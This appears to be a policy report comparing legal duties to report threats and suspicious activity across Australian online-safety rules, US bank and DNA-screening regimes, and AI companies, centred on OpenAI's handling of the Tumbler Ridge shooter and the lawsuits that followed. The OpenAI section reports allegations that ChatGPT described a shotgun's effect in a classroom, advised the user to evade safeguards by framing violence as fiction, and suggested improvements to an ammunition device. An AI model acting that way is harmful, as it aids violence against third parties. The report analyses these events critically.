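The bill received royal assent two days after its introduction in the Senate, according to the law firm Macpherson Kelley, and took effect the next day. LegalVision, another law firm, reports that the lack of public consultation worried the media, lawyers and online businesses.

The Act does not define a "reasonable time", perhaps because it was passed in a hurry. An hour could be too long during a live stream, while several days might be fine for a copy of an old video. According to the government's fact sheet, what is reasonable depends on the type and amount of material, any complaints about it, and the provider's resources. A small forum can therefore take longer than a large platform, but neither can know in advance how long it has.

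The Act also gives providers a reason to report too much. A company may not know who filmed a video or in which country, and it can be fined for failing to report but not for reporting by mistake. The sections added in 2019 contain no safe harbour, though, so a company still has some reason to be careful with private files. Over-reporting is probably a smaller problem here than with threats, because the evidence is a recording, as it usually is with CSAM.

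The government replies in the fact sheet that the offences "do not criminalise ignorance". Providers need not monitor their services, and negligently failing to notice a video is not enough for a conviction. Prosecutors also need the Attorney-General's consent to charge a foreign provider whose failure to report happened wholly abroad.

The government concedes that the Act has no explicit exemption for companies whose home country forbids a disclosure, but says the Act does not require them to break foreign law. An American host that finds a murder video in a private account may face this conflict, because the Stored Communications Act restricts what it can give to Australian police.

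It is hard to tell whether the duty has helped the police. The fact sheet gives no figures for referrals or prosecutions, and the Act does not require the government to publish them every year, whereas Germany's government must publish annual figures for Article 18 notices. The Act did require a review after two years, with a report to Parliament.

### Threats to life under the eSafety standards

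The eSafety Commissioner has since introduced a duty that covers some planned violence. The duty is in two industry standards, binding rules that the Commissioner can write if, for example, she rejects a code drafted by the industry. Both took effect on December 22, 2024. According to Medianet (2024), they apply to file storage such as Apple's iCloud and Google Drive, to chat and messaging services, and to "nudify" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs.

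Section 18 of the eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) sets out the duty for file storage and AI services. If a provider becomes aware of child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material on its service, and believes in good faith that the material is evidence of a "serious and immediate threat" to the life or physical safety of someone in Australia, it must report this to an enforcement authority as soon as practicable. The standard defines an enforcement authority as a police force or other law enforcement authority, without specifying that it must be Australian.

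Section 16 of the eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Relevant Electronic Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) imposes the same duty on messaging, email, dating and gaming services. It also covers text messages sent over public mobile networks, so it binds some carriers.

Both standards leave out most threats to kill. Suppose a man saves a note in his cloud storage saying he will shoot his former wife tonight. The threat is serious and immediate, but section 18 does not require the host to report it because the note is neither child exploitation material nor pro-terror material. Pro-terror material encourages, praises or gives instruction in terrorist acts, which under Australian law must serve a political, religious or ideological cause. If the note instead urged others to join him in attacking a mosque tonight, the host would have to report it once it became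 aware of the note. Article 18 would cover both notes.

Whether a company has this duty also depends on what kind of service it runs.

| Service | Does section 18 apply? |
|---|---|
| Consumer file and photo storage | Yes |
| High-risk (Tier 1) services, including pornography and "gore" sites where users post material | Yes |
| "High impact" generative AI services | Yes |
| Model distribution platforms | Yes |
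| Medium-risk (Tier 2) and low-risk (Tier 3) services | No |
| AI models supplied to businesses to build into their own products | No |

### Which AI companies the standards cover

A generative AI service is "high impact" if people can use it to produce material that Australian classifiers would rate X18+, the rating for explicit pornography, or would refuse to classify, including child abuse material and detailed instructions for crimes. After a public consultation, the eSafety Commissioner amended the definition to exclude services whose controls make the risk of producing such material "immaterial", according to the Commissioner's *Fact sheet Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024).

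The eSafety Commissioner's *Phase 1 Industry Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2024) accepts that some consumer services can meet this test. A provider may be able to assess a chatbot as Tier 2 if users cannot generate X18+ or unclassifiable material with it, even if they can generate milder adult content. The provider would then have no duty to report under section 18.

The category depends on what a model can produce, which is an odd way to decide which providers must report the threats they learn about. By stopping its chatbot from writing terrorist propaganda, a developer may escape the duty to report a user who pastes in his own manifesto and says he will act on it tonight.

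Still, the exclusion is hard to meet. In its 2025 guidance, the eSafety Commissioner treats a risk as immaterial only if such material is very unlikely to appear, because the consequences are almost always significant. It says general-purpose services typically carry some risk that users will get around their safeguards, even when the services clearly prohibit the material. It expects developers to filter training data, prompts and outputs. Users have repeatedly tricked leading chatbots into giving dangerous instructions, so a frontier AI developer could not safely assume that its chatbot is exempt.

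The standard treats developers that supply models to other businesses as low-risk enterprise services, to which section 18 does not apply. A business that builds a chatbot with one of these models has to assess its own service.

A model distribution platform is a site that makes AI models available and lets users upload their own. Its provider must report, for example, if it becomes aware that an uploader has posted terrorist instructions on a model's page and seems about to attack someone. The provider is not responsible under section 18 for what people generate after downloading a model, unless they store the results on the site or make them accessible through it. A developer that publishes only its own models on its own website does not run such a platform, because users cannot upload anything.

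Unlike American and EU law, the standards also require some services to search for illegal material. File storage, Tier 1 and high impact AI services must use appropriate technology to detect known CSAM. High impact AI services must also look for known pro-terror material, and for CSAM in their training data, prompts and outputs. Providers are exempt from detecting known material where doing so is not technically feasible or would weaken encryption, but they must then take appropriate alternative action. A company therefore cannot avoid reporting by choosing not to look. The duty to search does not cover ordinary conversations about killing someone.

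A court can fine an individual up to 30,000 penalty units (A$9.9 million at the December 2025 rate) for breaching a standard. The maximum for a company is A$49.5 million, far more than under section 474.33. The Commissioner says it generally pursues systemic failures rather than isolated incidents. A company with no process for reporting threats therefore seems to be at greater risk than one that misjudged a single user.

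### Sharing intelligence about scams

Scams often pass through several companies. A fraudster might advertise a fake investment on social media, text the people who respond, and have them transfer money to a bank account he controls. The platform, the carrier and the bank each see one step. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework is meant to bring this information together.

According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the framework defines a scam as an attempt to deceive a consumer that would cause loss or harm if it succeeded. A company has "actionable scam intelligence" when, roughly, it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is using its service for a scam. It must then investigate, take reasonable steps to disrupt the activity, and report the intelligence to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the consumer regulator.

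The ACCC supervises the whole framework and the digital platforms in particular. ASIC supervises the banks and a separate regulator supervises the carriers, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework* page. Sending reports to a consumer regulator makes sense when the main aim is to warn other companies and stop payments, though the police may still need the same information to catch the fraudster.

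The framework is much closer to a duty to monitor than section 474.33 is. Under the government's May 2026 draft code, banks would have to monitor accounts and transactions for signs of scams, warn customers and block accounts associated with scams. The government also proposed that companies automatically repay victims' verified losses below A$3,000, and that companies in breach of their obligations should normally share larger losses equally.

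Most of this has not started.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The Act takes effect, but binds no company until the government designates its sector |
| May 2026 | The government designates banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms |
| August 2026 | The government makes the first rules, which exempt some companies in each sector |
| September 1, 2026 | Deadline for companies to join the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), which will settle disputes |
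| March 31, 2027 | Most of the duties begin |
| End of 2027 | The duty to report scam intelligence is due to begin |

The designation is Treasury's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2026* (2026), and the Federal Register of Legislation (2026) lists the August rules. In late October, Martin (2026) reported in *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework* that AFCA was preparing to start hearing scam complaints in March. The duty to report takes effect last because the government still has to write the rules on what companies must share. No company yet has to send the ACCC scam intelligence under the framework, and there is no evidence of how well such reports work.

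The first digital platforms covered are social media, instant messaging and search engines, according to Bright Law's *Mandatory scams prevention requirement for banks, telcos and digital platforms*. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing text messages, the carrier and the victim's bank may have to report the scam, but the chatbot's developer probably will not have to. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine, much as ChatGPT now does in the EU.

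## Banks and DNA synthesis companies

Australia's planned scam reports resemble a system that American banks have run since the 1990s. A US bank must tell the Treasury when it suspects that a customer is handling criminal money, and this is the longest-running large reporting system based on suspicion alone. Companies that make DNA to order have a newer, mostly voluntary system meant to stop someone from building a dangerous virus.

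### How a suspicious activity report works

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the Treasury require reports from financial institutions. *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on a transaction of at least $5,000 if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the customer is handling the proceeds of crime or trying to evade the Act's other rules. The bank must also file if the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation.

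That last ground is very broad. If a retired teacher receives $8,000 from abroad and forwards it the same day, the bank may have to report her even though it cannot name a crime. "Reason to suspect" also means a bank can break the rule by missing signs it should have noticed, whereas § 2258A punishes only companies that actually knew.

The bank must file the report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, within 30 calendar days of first detecting the facts behind it. If it has not identified a suspect, it gets up to 30 more days. If the crime needs immediate attention, the bank must also call law enforcement straight away. It must keep its supporting documents for five years and give them to investigators on request.

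The safe harbour protects the bank and its staff from liability to anyone for filing a report, even one the rule did not require. The regulation does not mention good faith as a condition.

The bank must not tell the customer about the report, and it must refuse if the customer's lawyer subpoenas a copy. A money launderer who knew of a report could move the money before the police acted. But an innocent customer may find her account closed and never learn why. In September 2026 regulators reminded banks that they may discuss the facts behind a report if they do not reveal that it exists. For example, a bank may tell a customer that an account closure may relate to suspected fraud, or ask where some money came from, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

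Unlike providers under § 2258A or Article 18 of the DSA, banks also have to look for suspicious activity. They must monitor their customers' transactions and verify who the customers are, as the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, explains in GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022). (The proposed identity checks on cloud customers borrowed from this.)

### What the reports achieve

Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports on cash transactions above $10,000, which require no suspicion.

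Banks doubt that the police use most of these reports. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018 for *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017, those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs, or about one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The 19 banks employed over 14,000 people to comply with the Act and related rules, and spent about $2.4 billion on compliance.

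The institute has an interest in a low figure because its members would save money if they had to report less. Investigators can also read a SAR in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, so the share of reports they use may be well above 4%.

Government figures look better but are also hard to interpret. FinCEN reports that 11.7% of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service opened in fiscal 2025 began with a report under the Act, usually a SAR. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes this as the fourth annual decline in a row. Yet 88.6% of the investigations had at least one report associated with the main suspect, so the reports seem to help investigators build cases much more often than they start them. The 88.6% figure may overstate how useful the reports are, since a tax suspect who runs a cash business would probably have some on file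 anyway. At the FBI, 38.8% of active investigations into complex financial crime were linked to a SAR or cash report, as were 15.1% of those into international terrorism.

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72% of their personnel had used the reports between 2015 and 2018. But the 2022 audit found that agencies mostly do not record what the reports contribute. Congress had told the Justice Department to compile annual statistics, including how often reports led to arrests and convictions, but none of the agencies the department contacted supplied them. FinCEN therefore cannot give banks comprehensive feedback on which of their reports were useful.

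### Why banks report too much

Banks can be fined heavily for failing to report suspicious activity. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, and in August 2026 it fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act. Banks face no penalty for reporting an innocent customer, and the safe harbour protects them from lawsuits, so they have good reason to file whenever they are in doubt. Critics call this defensive filing. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, the banking lobbyist compared the system, before senators, to a police force that punishes officers mostly for the arrests they don't make.

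Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, analysed the problem with a formal economic model. Banks in the model monitor transactions and decide which to report, and the government uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. If the fines for missing a launderer are too high, banks report transactions they hardly suspect, and investigators learn less from each report. In the extreme case, banks report every transaction and investigators learn nothing from the reports.

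The Bank Policy Institute found that banks spend an average of 21.41 hours on each SAR, while FinCEN estimates 1.98 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. But presumably much of that time goes into investigating the alert, which a bank has to do even if it decides not to file. The wages for those hours are also small compared with a nine-figure fine.

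Some evidence from Italy suggests that pressure on banks can work. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared the reports Italian banks filed before and after official inspections. The inspections led banks to file more, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. More reporting therefore doesn't necessarily mean more noise, though this doesn't refute Takáts, whose argument concerns excessive fines.

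The US Treasury now accepts much of the banks' complaint. In September 2025 its under secretary John Hurley said the system often overwhelms law enforcement with SARs that are not useful, according to Orrick's *Treasury’s Hurley favors a less burdensome, outcome-based compliance process* (2025). The next month, FinCEN (2025) and the bank regulators told banks they need not file a SAR just because a customer's cash transactions are close to $10,000. They also said banks need not separately review the account after each SAR or document a decision not to file. FinCEN had previously encouraged banks to document such decisions, which may have made filing the easier choice.

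In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) went further, proposing that once a bank had properly set up a compliance programme, its regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures in running that programme. This would weaken the incentive to file reports defensively, though banks might miss more real launderers. The rule was still a proposal in late October.

### Why bank records have less constitutional protection

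Congress can make banks monitor their customers, but a similar law for email companies might turn every scan into a government search. Much of this difference stems from *United States v. Miller* (1976). Federal agents who suspected Mitch Miller of running an illegal whiskey still used subpoenas, which he argued were defective, to get copies of his cheques and statements from two banks. The Supreme Court held that he could not object because he had no legitimate expectation of privacy in these documents, which were the banks' own business records and contained information he had given them voluntarily. Two years later, Congress gave bank customers some protection by statute, but that protection does not stop banks from filing SARs.

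The same reasoning may not apply to conversations. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI had obtained months of phone location records about a robbery suspect, Timothy Carpenter, without a warrant. The government argued that these were business records too, since they belonged to his carriers. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that obtaining them was a search, which generally required a warrant. Location records reveal far more about a person's life than cheques do, and a phone creates them automatically, so its owner does not really volunteer them. The court called its decision narrow and left *Miller* in force.

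Chatbot users type every word deliberately, which makes their case look more like *Miller*. But a year of conversations may reveal more about someone's health, marriage and politics than a year of locations. Email is probably the closer comparison, and in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) the Sixth Circuit held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their emails even though the provider can read them. If courts treat chatbot conversations the same way, a law forcing developers to search them for crimes would have the same weakness as compulsory scanning for CSAM.

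### Screening DNA orders

Researchers can send a DNA sequence to a supplier online and receive the molecule by post. Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare each sequence with "sequences of concern", such as genes from dangerous viruses, and check whether the customer is a real scientist with a legitimate use for the order. Vaccine researchers order dangerous sequences too, so a match alone is weak evidence of misuse. The supplier can hold the order while an employee asks questions, and if the answers are unconvincing, it can refuse the order and contact the FBI.

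The US government first recommended screening in 2010, as a voluntary practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House made it a condition of federal research money. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal life-science grants could buy only from suppliers that followed it. Those suppliers had to attest, among other things, that they reported suspicious orders to the FBI, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff of Georgia (2026) asked whether they had done so.

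The replacement policy came on November 5, 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check their customers and screen orders. The government will phase in the policy over 340 days. It is less clear whether suppliers will also have to report suspicious orders to the FBI.

| Where | Status of DNA screening in late 2026 |
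|---|---|
| United States, federally funded research | A condition of funding, which the government is phasing in until about October 2027 |
| United States, all other customers | Voluntary |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary, under government guidance from October 2024 that does not appear to have become binding |
| European Union | Voluntary; the Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which does not appear to have become law |

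Suppliers in these places therefore seem to have no general legal duty to report a suspicious DNA order. An American supplier that ignores the new policy may lose customers with federal grants, but it can still sell to everyone else. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close this gap. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) points out that American rules may still spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers have a reason to follow them.

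Biosecurity experts broadly welcomed the policy but identified several gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that suppliers have to screen only sequences of 50 base pairs or more, so a terrorist could order shorter fragments from several companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. She added that someone can modify an existing pathogen without ordering its DNA.

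### What AI developers could borrow

Banks offer a fairly good model for handling reports of fraud. They report routine suspicions in writing to a central bureau and call the police when a crime needs immediate attention. An AI company could do the same, so local police would receive only the urgent cases directly.

A chatbot developer would find it harder than a bank to decide what to report. A bank sees an amount, a sender and a recipient, and can compare them with years of the customer's history. A developer may see only a request for a polite email about an overdue invoice, which could come from a fraudster or an accountant. A conversation has no equivalent of the $5,000 threshold, so a "reason to suspect" standard would cover far more innocent people. The bank may also detect the fraud later, when the victim pays, and FinCEN warned financial institutions in November 2024 about fraud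 schemes that use deepfakes. A developer's report would therefore add most if it arrived before any money moved.

Criminals can evade detection by both banks and DNA suppliers by splitting up their activity. Bank customers break large cash deposits into small ones, the terrorist Esvelt describes would order a virus's DNA in pieces, and a chatbot user could put each part of a dangerous question to a different chatbot. American law permits registered financial institutions to share information with one another to identify money laundering or terrorism, and filers mentioned this sharing in more than 65,000 suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025. A similar permission could help AI developers recognise a user whom another company had banned, though a user banned by mistake might then be banned everywhere.

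DNA screening would transfer most easily to AI tools that design genetic sequences. A developer could run the tool's output through the same software that DNA suppliers use, and ask the user for credentials if the software found a match. Screening is less suited to ordinary conversations, because no list of sequences can show whether someone who asks how a virus spreads is a student or a terrorist, and a developer often knows much less about its users than a supplier that ships to a laboratory. But the developer could still ask first, as suppliers do, and withhold a detailed answer until the user had shown a legitimate need for it.

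DNA suppliers also have a reason to keep some of their rules secret. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Until then, it wants to keep criminals from working out which suppliers might let an order through (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). AI companies could defend their vague referral policies on the same grounds. The argument is weaker for them, because many chatbot users are grieving, angry or writing fiction, and these users have a stronger claim to know what might get them reported to the police.

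## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 24, 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI to find out why it had not told the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge two weeks earlier. Two days later, OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's account in a letter to Solomon (O'Leary, 2026).

### From the flag to the shooting

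In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, in which she had described scenarios involving gun violence. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", O'Leary wrote.

Some employees thought the messages pointed to possible real-world violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police, according to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (2026). British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders overruled them. The allegation, which no court has tested, relies on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over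 Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

Van Rootselaar opened another ChatGPT account after the ban. OpenAI tries to detect banned users who do this, but it found her new account only after her name became public.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Some reports give nine deaths because they include hers. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting, and gave police the second account upon discovering it. In April, Altman apologised to the town, writing, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026).

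### What the conversations contained

At first the debate was mostly about what OpenAI had read but not passed on. In September the magazine *Mother Jones* reported on ChatGPT's replies to the shooter. The replies included a vivid description of how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and advice on getting around the chatbot's safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026). In November the magazine reported, citing unnamed sources, that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later suggested improvements to it.

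Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, responded to the September report by asking the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that the criminal law already applies to technology companies as it does to others.

OpenAI says in court that the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). The plaintiffs claim that updates in the autumn of 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI answers that she complained about the newer versions and said she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

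These numbers help OpenAI defend its product, but they do not help it defend not reporting the user to police. If the model refused her requests 1,800 times, the company had repeated signs that she was asking for things she should not have. A refusal does not mean that an employee saw the prompt, and some of the refusals may have had nothing to do with violence, but the total still makes it harder to argue that the company had little warning.

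OpenAI asked the court to keep the chat logs sealed. On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused and allowed only narrow redactions, such as for weapons instructions. OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She did not rule out that it could, so developers still cannot be sure whether the Act applies.

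OpenAI's argument about the Act is also in tension with O'Leary's promise to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, because the Act's emergency exception covers only disclosures to American authorities.

### A looser test for referrals

In 2025 OpenAI referred a user to the police only if it saw an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Geist, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). O'Leary wrote to Solomon that the company had refined its criteria "several months ago" with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Reviewers can now find a risk of imminent violence even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025.

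She did not say whether OpenAI had reexamined other accounts it had banned under the old criteria, though doing so seems an obvious step. The work with experts probably began before the shooting, and if OpenAI had applied the new criteria to old bans, it might have found Van Rootselaar's account in time.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company reviews suspected misuse. Software flags an account or conversation using classifiers, reasoning models and lists of known material. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged messages and the surrounding conversation, and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer may dismiss the case, find a violation that leads to a ban, or escalate it. A small number of cases are investigated further, using "structured criteria" to assess the risk, and outside experts help with the hard ones. OpenAI notifies the police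 if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

The wording of the test has therefore hardly changed, but different evidence can now satisfy it. Suppose a user asks how to conceal a shotgun and writes for weeks about hating his old school, but never mentions a plan. Under the old criteria, OpenAI might only have banned him. Now it might also call the police. OpenAI has not published the structured criteria, so the public cannot tell which cases now meet the test.

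Besides reporting to the police, OpenAI may notify parents when it detects acute distress in a teenager, but only if they have linked their account to their child's. In July it extended these alerts to cases where it deactivates a teenager's account for violating its rules on violence. A parent may know things a reviewer cannot see, such as whether the child is writing a story or has access to a gun.

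### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI announced on October 30 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. The total presumably excludes its CSAM reports, which are far more numerous.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much the looser test changed the number of referrals. OpenAI also did not say how many conversations its staff had reviewed, so the 200-plus referrals could be most of the worrying cases or a tiny fraction of them.

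OpenAI did not break down its referrals by outcome either, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). It linked to news stories about two referrals that had made a difference, but two successes out of more than 200 do not show how often its referrals are right. A useful account would include how often the police found a weapon, made an arrest or closed the case without action. It would also count the cases where OpenAI reviewed a user, decided against a referral and later learned of an attack. Tumbler Ridge is the only widely known example of such a case, and the public learned of it only because of the massacre and leaks.

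Because OpenAI does not list the countries involved, its total does not separate referrals that the law may have required from voluntary ones. If ChatGPT is a hosting service, Article 18 of the DSA may have required a referral about a user in Lyon, while the same referral about a user in Ohio is voluntary.

OpenAI's first Community Safety Report may fill some of these gaps. The company plans to publish it in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data" but has not said which data.

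In the same announcement, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and that it might pause the user's account if this happens repeatedly. This could stop the chatbot from encouraging the user. It could also lead the user to switch to a competitor, as Van Rootselaar said she would, and OpenAI could not see or report their conversations there.

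### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic made at least two referrals about six weeks apart in late summer 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both, drawing on police documents reported by The San Francisco Standard, Gizmodo and The Next Web.

| | OpenAI, June 2025 | Anthropic, August 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wrote | Scenarios involving gun violence | That he had bought an AR-15 rifle and would target Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | That she would shoot up a Florida sheriff's office, and later that she had a new gun |
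| What the company did | Banned the account | Banned the account and told San Francisco police | Told law enforcement |
| What followed | She killed eight people eight months later | No arrest or charge by September 4 | Deputies arrested her on a felony charge |

Both of Anthropic's users named a target and claimed to have a gun, so they might well have met OpenAI's old test too. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do with a user like Van Rootselaar. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic itself was also the target, and most companies would call the police about a threat to their own staff. Even so, Anthropic received the threat on a Friday afternoon and did not notify the police until Tuesday morning, which is slow for a threat it took seriously.

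The man in San Francisco said he had been joking, and the woman in Florida said she used Claude as a diary. Either could be telling the truth, but Anthropic could not tell from a transcript. If a company waits until it is sure before reporting, it will sometimes report too late.

Brinsa notes that Anthropic has published what it may disclose, but not who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold. Cheon and colleagues found the same lack of specific criteria at all six companies they studied. OpenAI has published more about its process than Anthropic, largely because it had more to explain after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

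### The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge

No statute required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar, so the victims are asking American courts to find a duty under negligence law. They have to show that OpenAI owed them a duty of reasonable care, breached that duty, and caused their injuries by doing so.

The law firm Edelson PC (2026) filed seven suits in San Francisco on April 29. Thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on September 2, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). British Columbia sued on September 21, seeking damages for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care. It also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, which could in effect impose a legal reporting duty on OpenAI alone.

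OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). Its lawyers argued that any case belongs in British Columbia, as Proctor reported in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The province's decision to sue in San Francisco seems to weaken that argument. But the location matters because the victims' best precedent is Californian and would not bind a Canadian court.

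That precedent is *Tarasoff*, the 1976 decision on therapists whose patients threaten violence. OpenAI argues in a motion that it has no such "special duty to warn". The unredacted version became public on December 7. OpenAI had filed the motion weeks earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

### Does *Tarasoff* fit a chatbot company?

*Tarasoff* requires a therapist to take reasonable care to protect a patient's identifiable victim. Lior explains that since 2013, therapists in California have been able to satisfy this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

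The duty arises from the therapist's relationship with the patient. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and meets none of them, but some confide in ChatGPT for months. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a developer can become a fiduciary, someone bound to act in another's interest, when it controls a system that users have come to rely on. This argument is of limited help to the victims, because Lange's duties protect users and the victims need a duty that protects other people.

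*Tarasoff* imposed a duty to protect third parties on therapists, even though they owe their patients confidentiality. Lior thinks it would be easier to impose such a duty on software companies, which promise less confidentiality. But a company that owes its users little confidentiality also looks less like a therapist, which weakens the claim that there is a special relationship.

Therapists also have training in assessing dangerous patients, though their assessments are often wrong. OpenAI now has mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases, so it will find it harder to argue that it lacks expertise, although these experts still cannot interview the user.

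The victims' case is strongest on foreseeability. OpenAI's software flagged the account, people read it, the company banned it, and some employees wanted to call the police. Lior calls the case relatively straightforward for much the same reason. OpenAI's best reply is probably that it could not tell whom Van Rootselaar would attack, or when. Some courts ask only whether the harm was foreseeable, while others require a closer link to a particular victim. Under the stricter approach, the plaintiffs might need evidence that she had singled out the school.

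OpenAI had less control over Van Rootselaar than a therapist has over a patient. It could not seek to have her confined or take away her guns. It could close her account, but she opened another after it did. However, OpenAI designed the system that answered her, and a therapist who helped a patient improve his ammunition would be held responsible for that help as well as for failing to warn.

For this reason, the product liability claims may matter more than *Tarasoff*. One complaint alleges that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, "was built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". If the plaintiffs win on that theory, AI companies will have a strong reason to change what their chatbots write, but not necessarily to report more users.

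The victims must also prove that a report would have made a difference. Police would have received the report eight months before the attack, and it would have concerned a teenager who OpenAI did not think was planning anything imminent. In *Tarasoff*, clinicians gave campus police a more specific warning about their patient, Prosenjit Poddar. The police found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from Tatiana Tarasoff, whom he later killed.

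### Other cases

OpenAI is using similar defences in a suit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If OpenAI knew nothing of his plans, the case against it is weaker on foreseeability than the Tumbler Ridge case. The widow of a man killed in the attack has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A free speech defence fits claims about what ChatGPT wrote better than claims about what OpenAI failed to tell the police.

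A California stalking case looks more like *Tarasoff*. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, the plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, says OpenAI had once deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She says the company failed to suspend his access or warn the people named in his chat logs. Her complaint, excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), refers to harmful conduct "directed at identifiable individuals", close to the wording of the therapist's duty. If her account is right, OpenAI had names and could have warned those people as well as the police.

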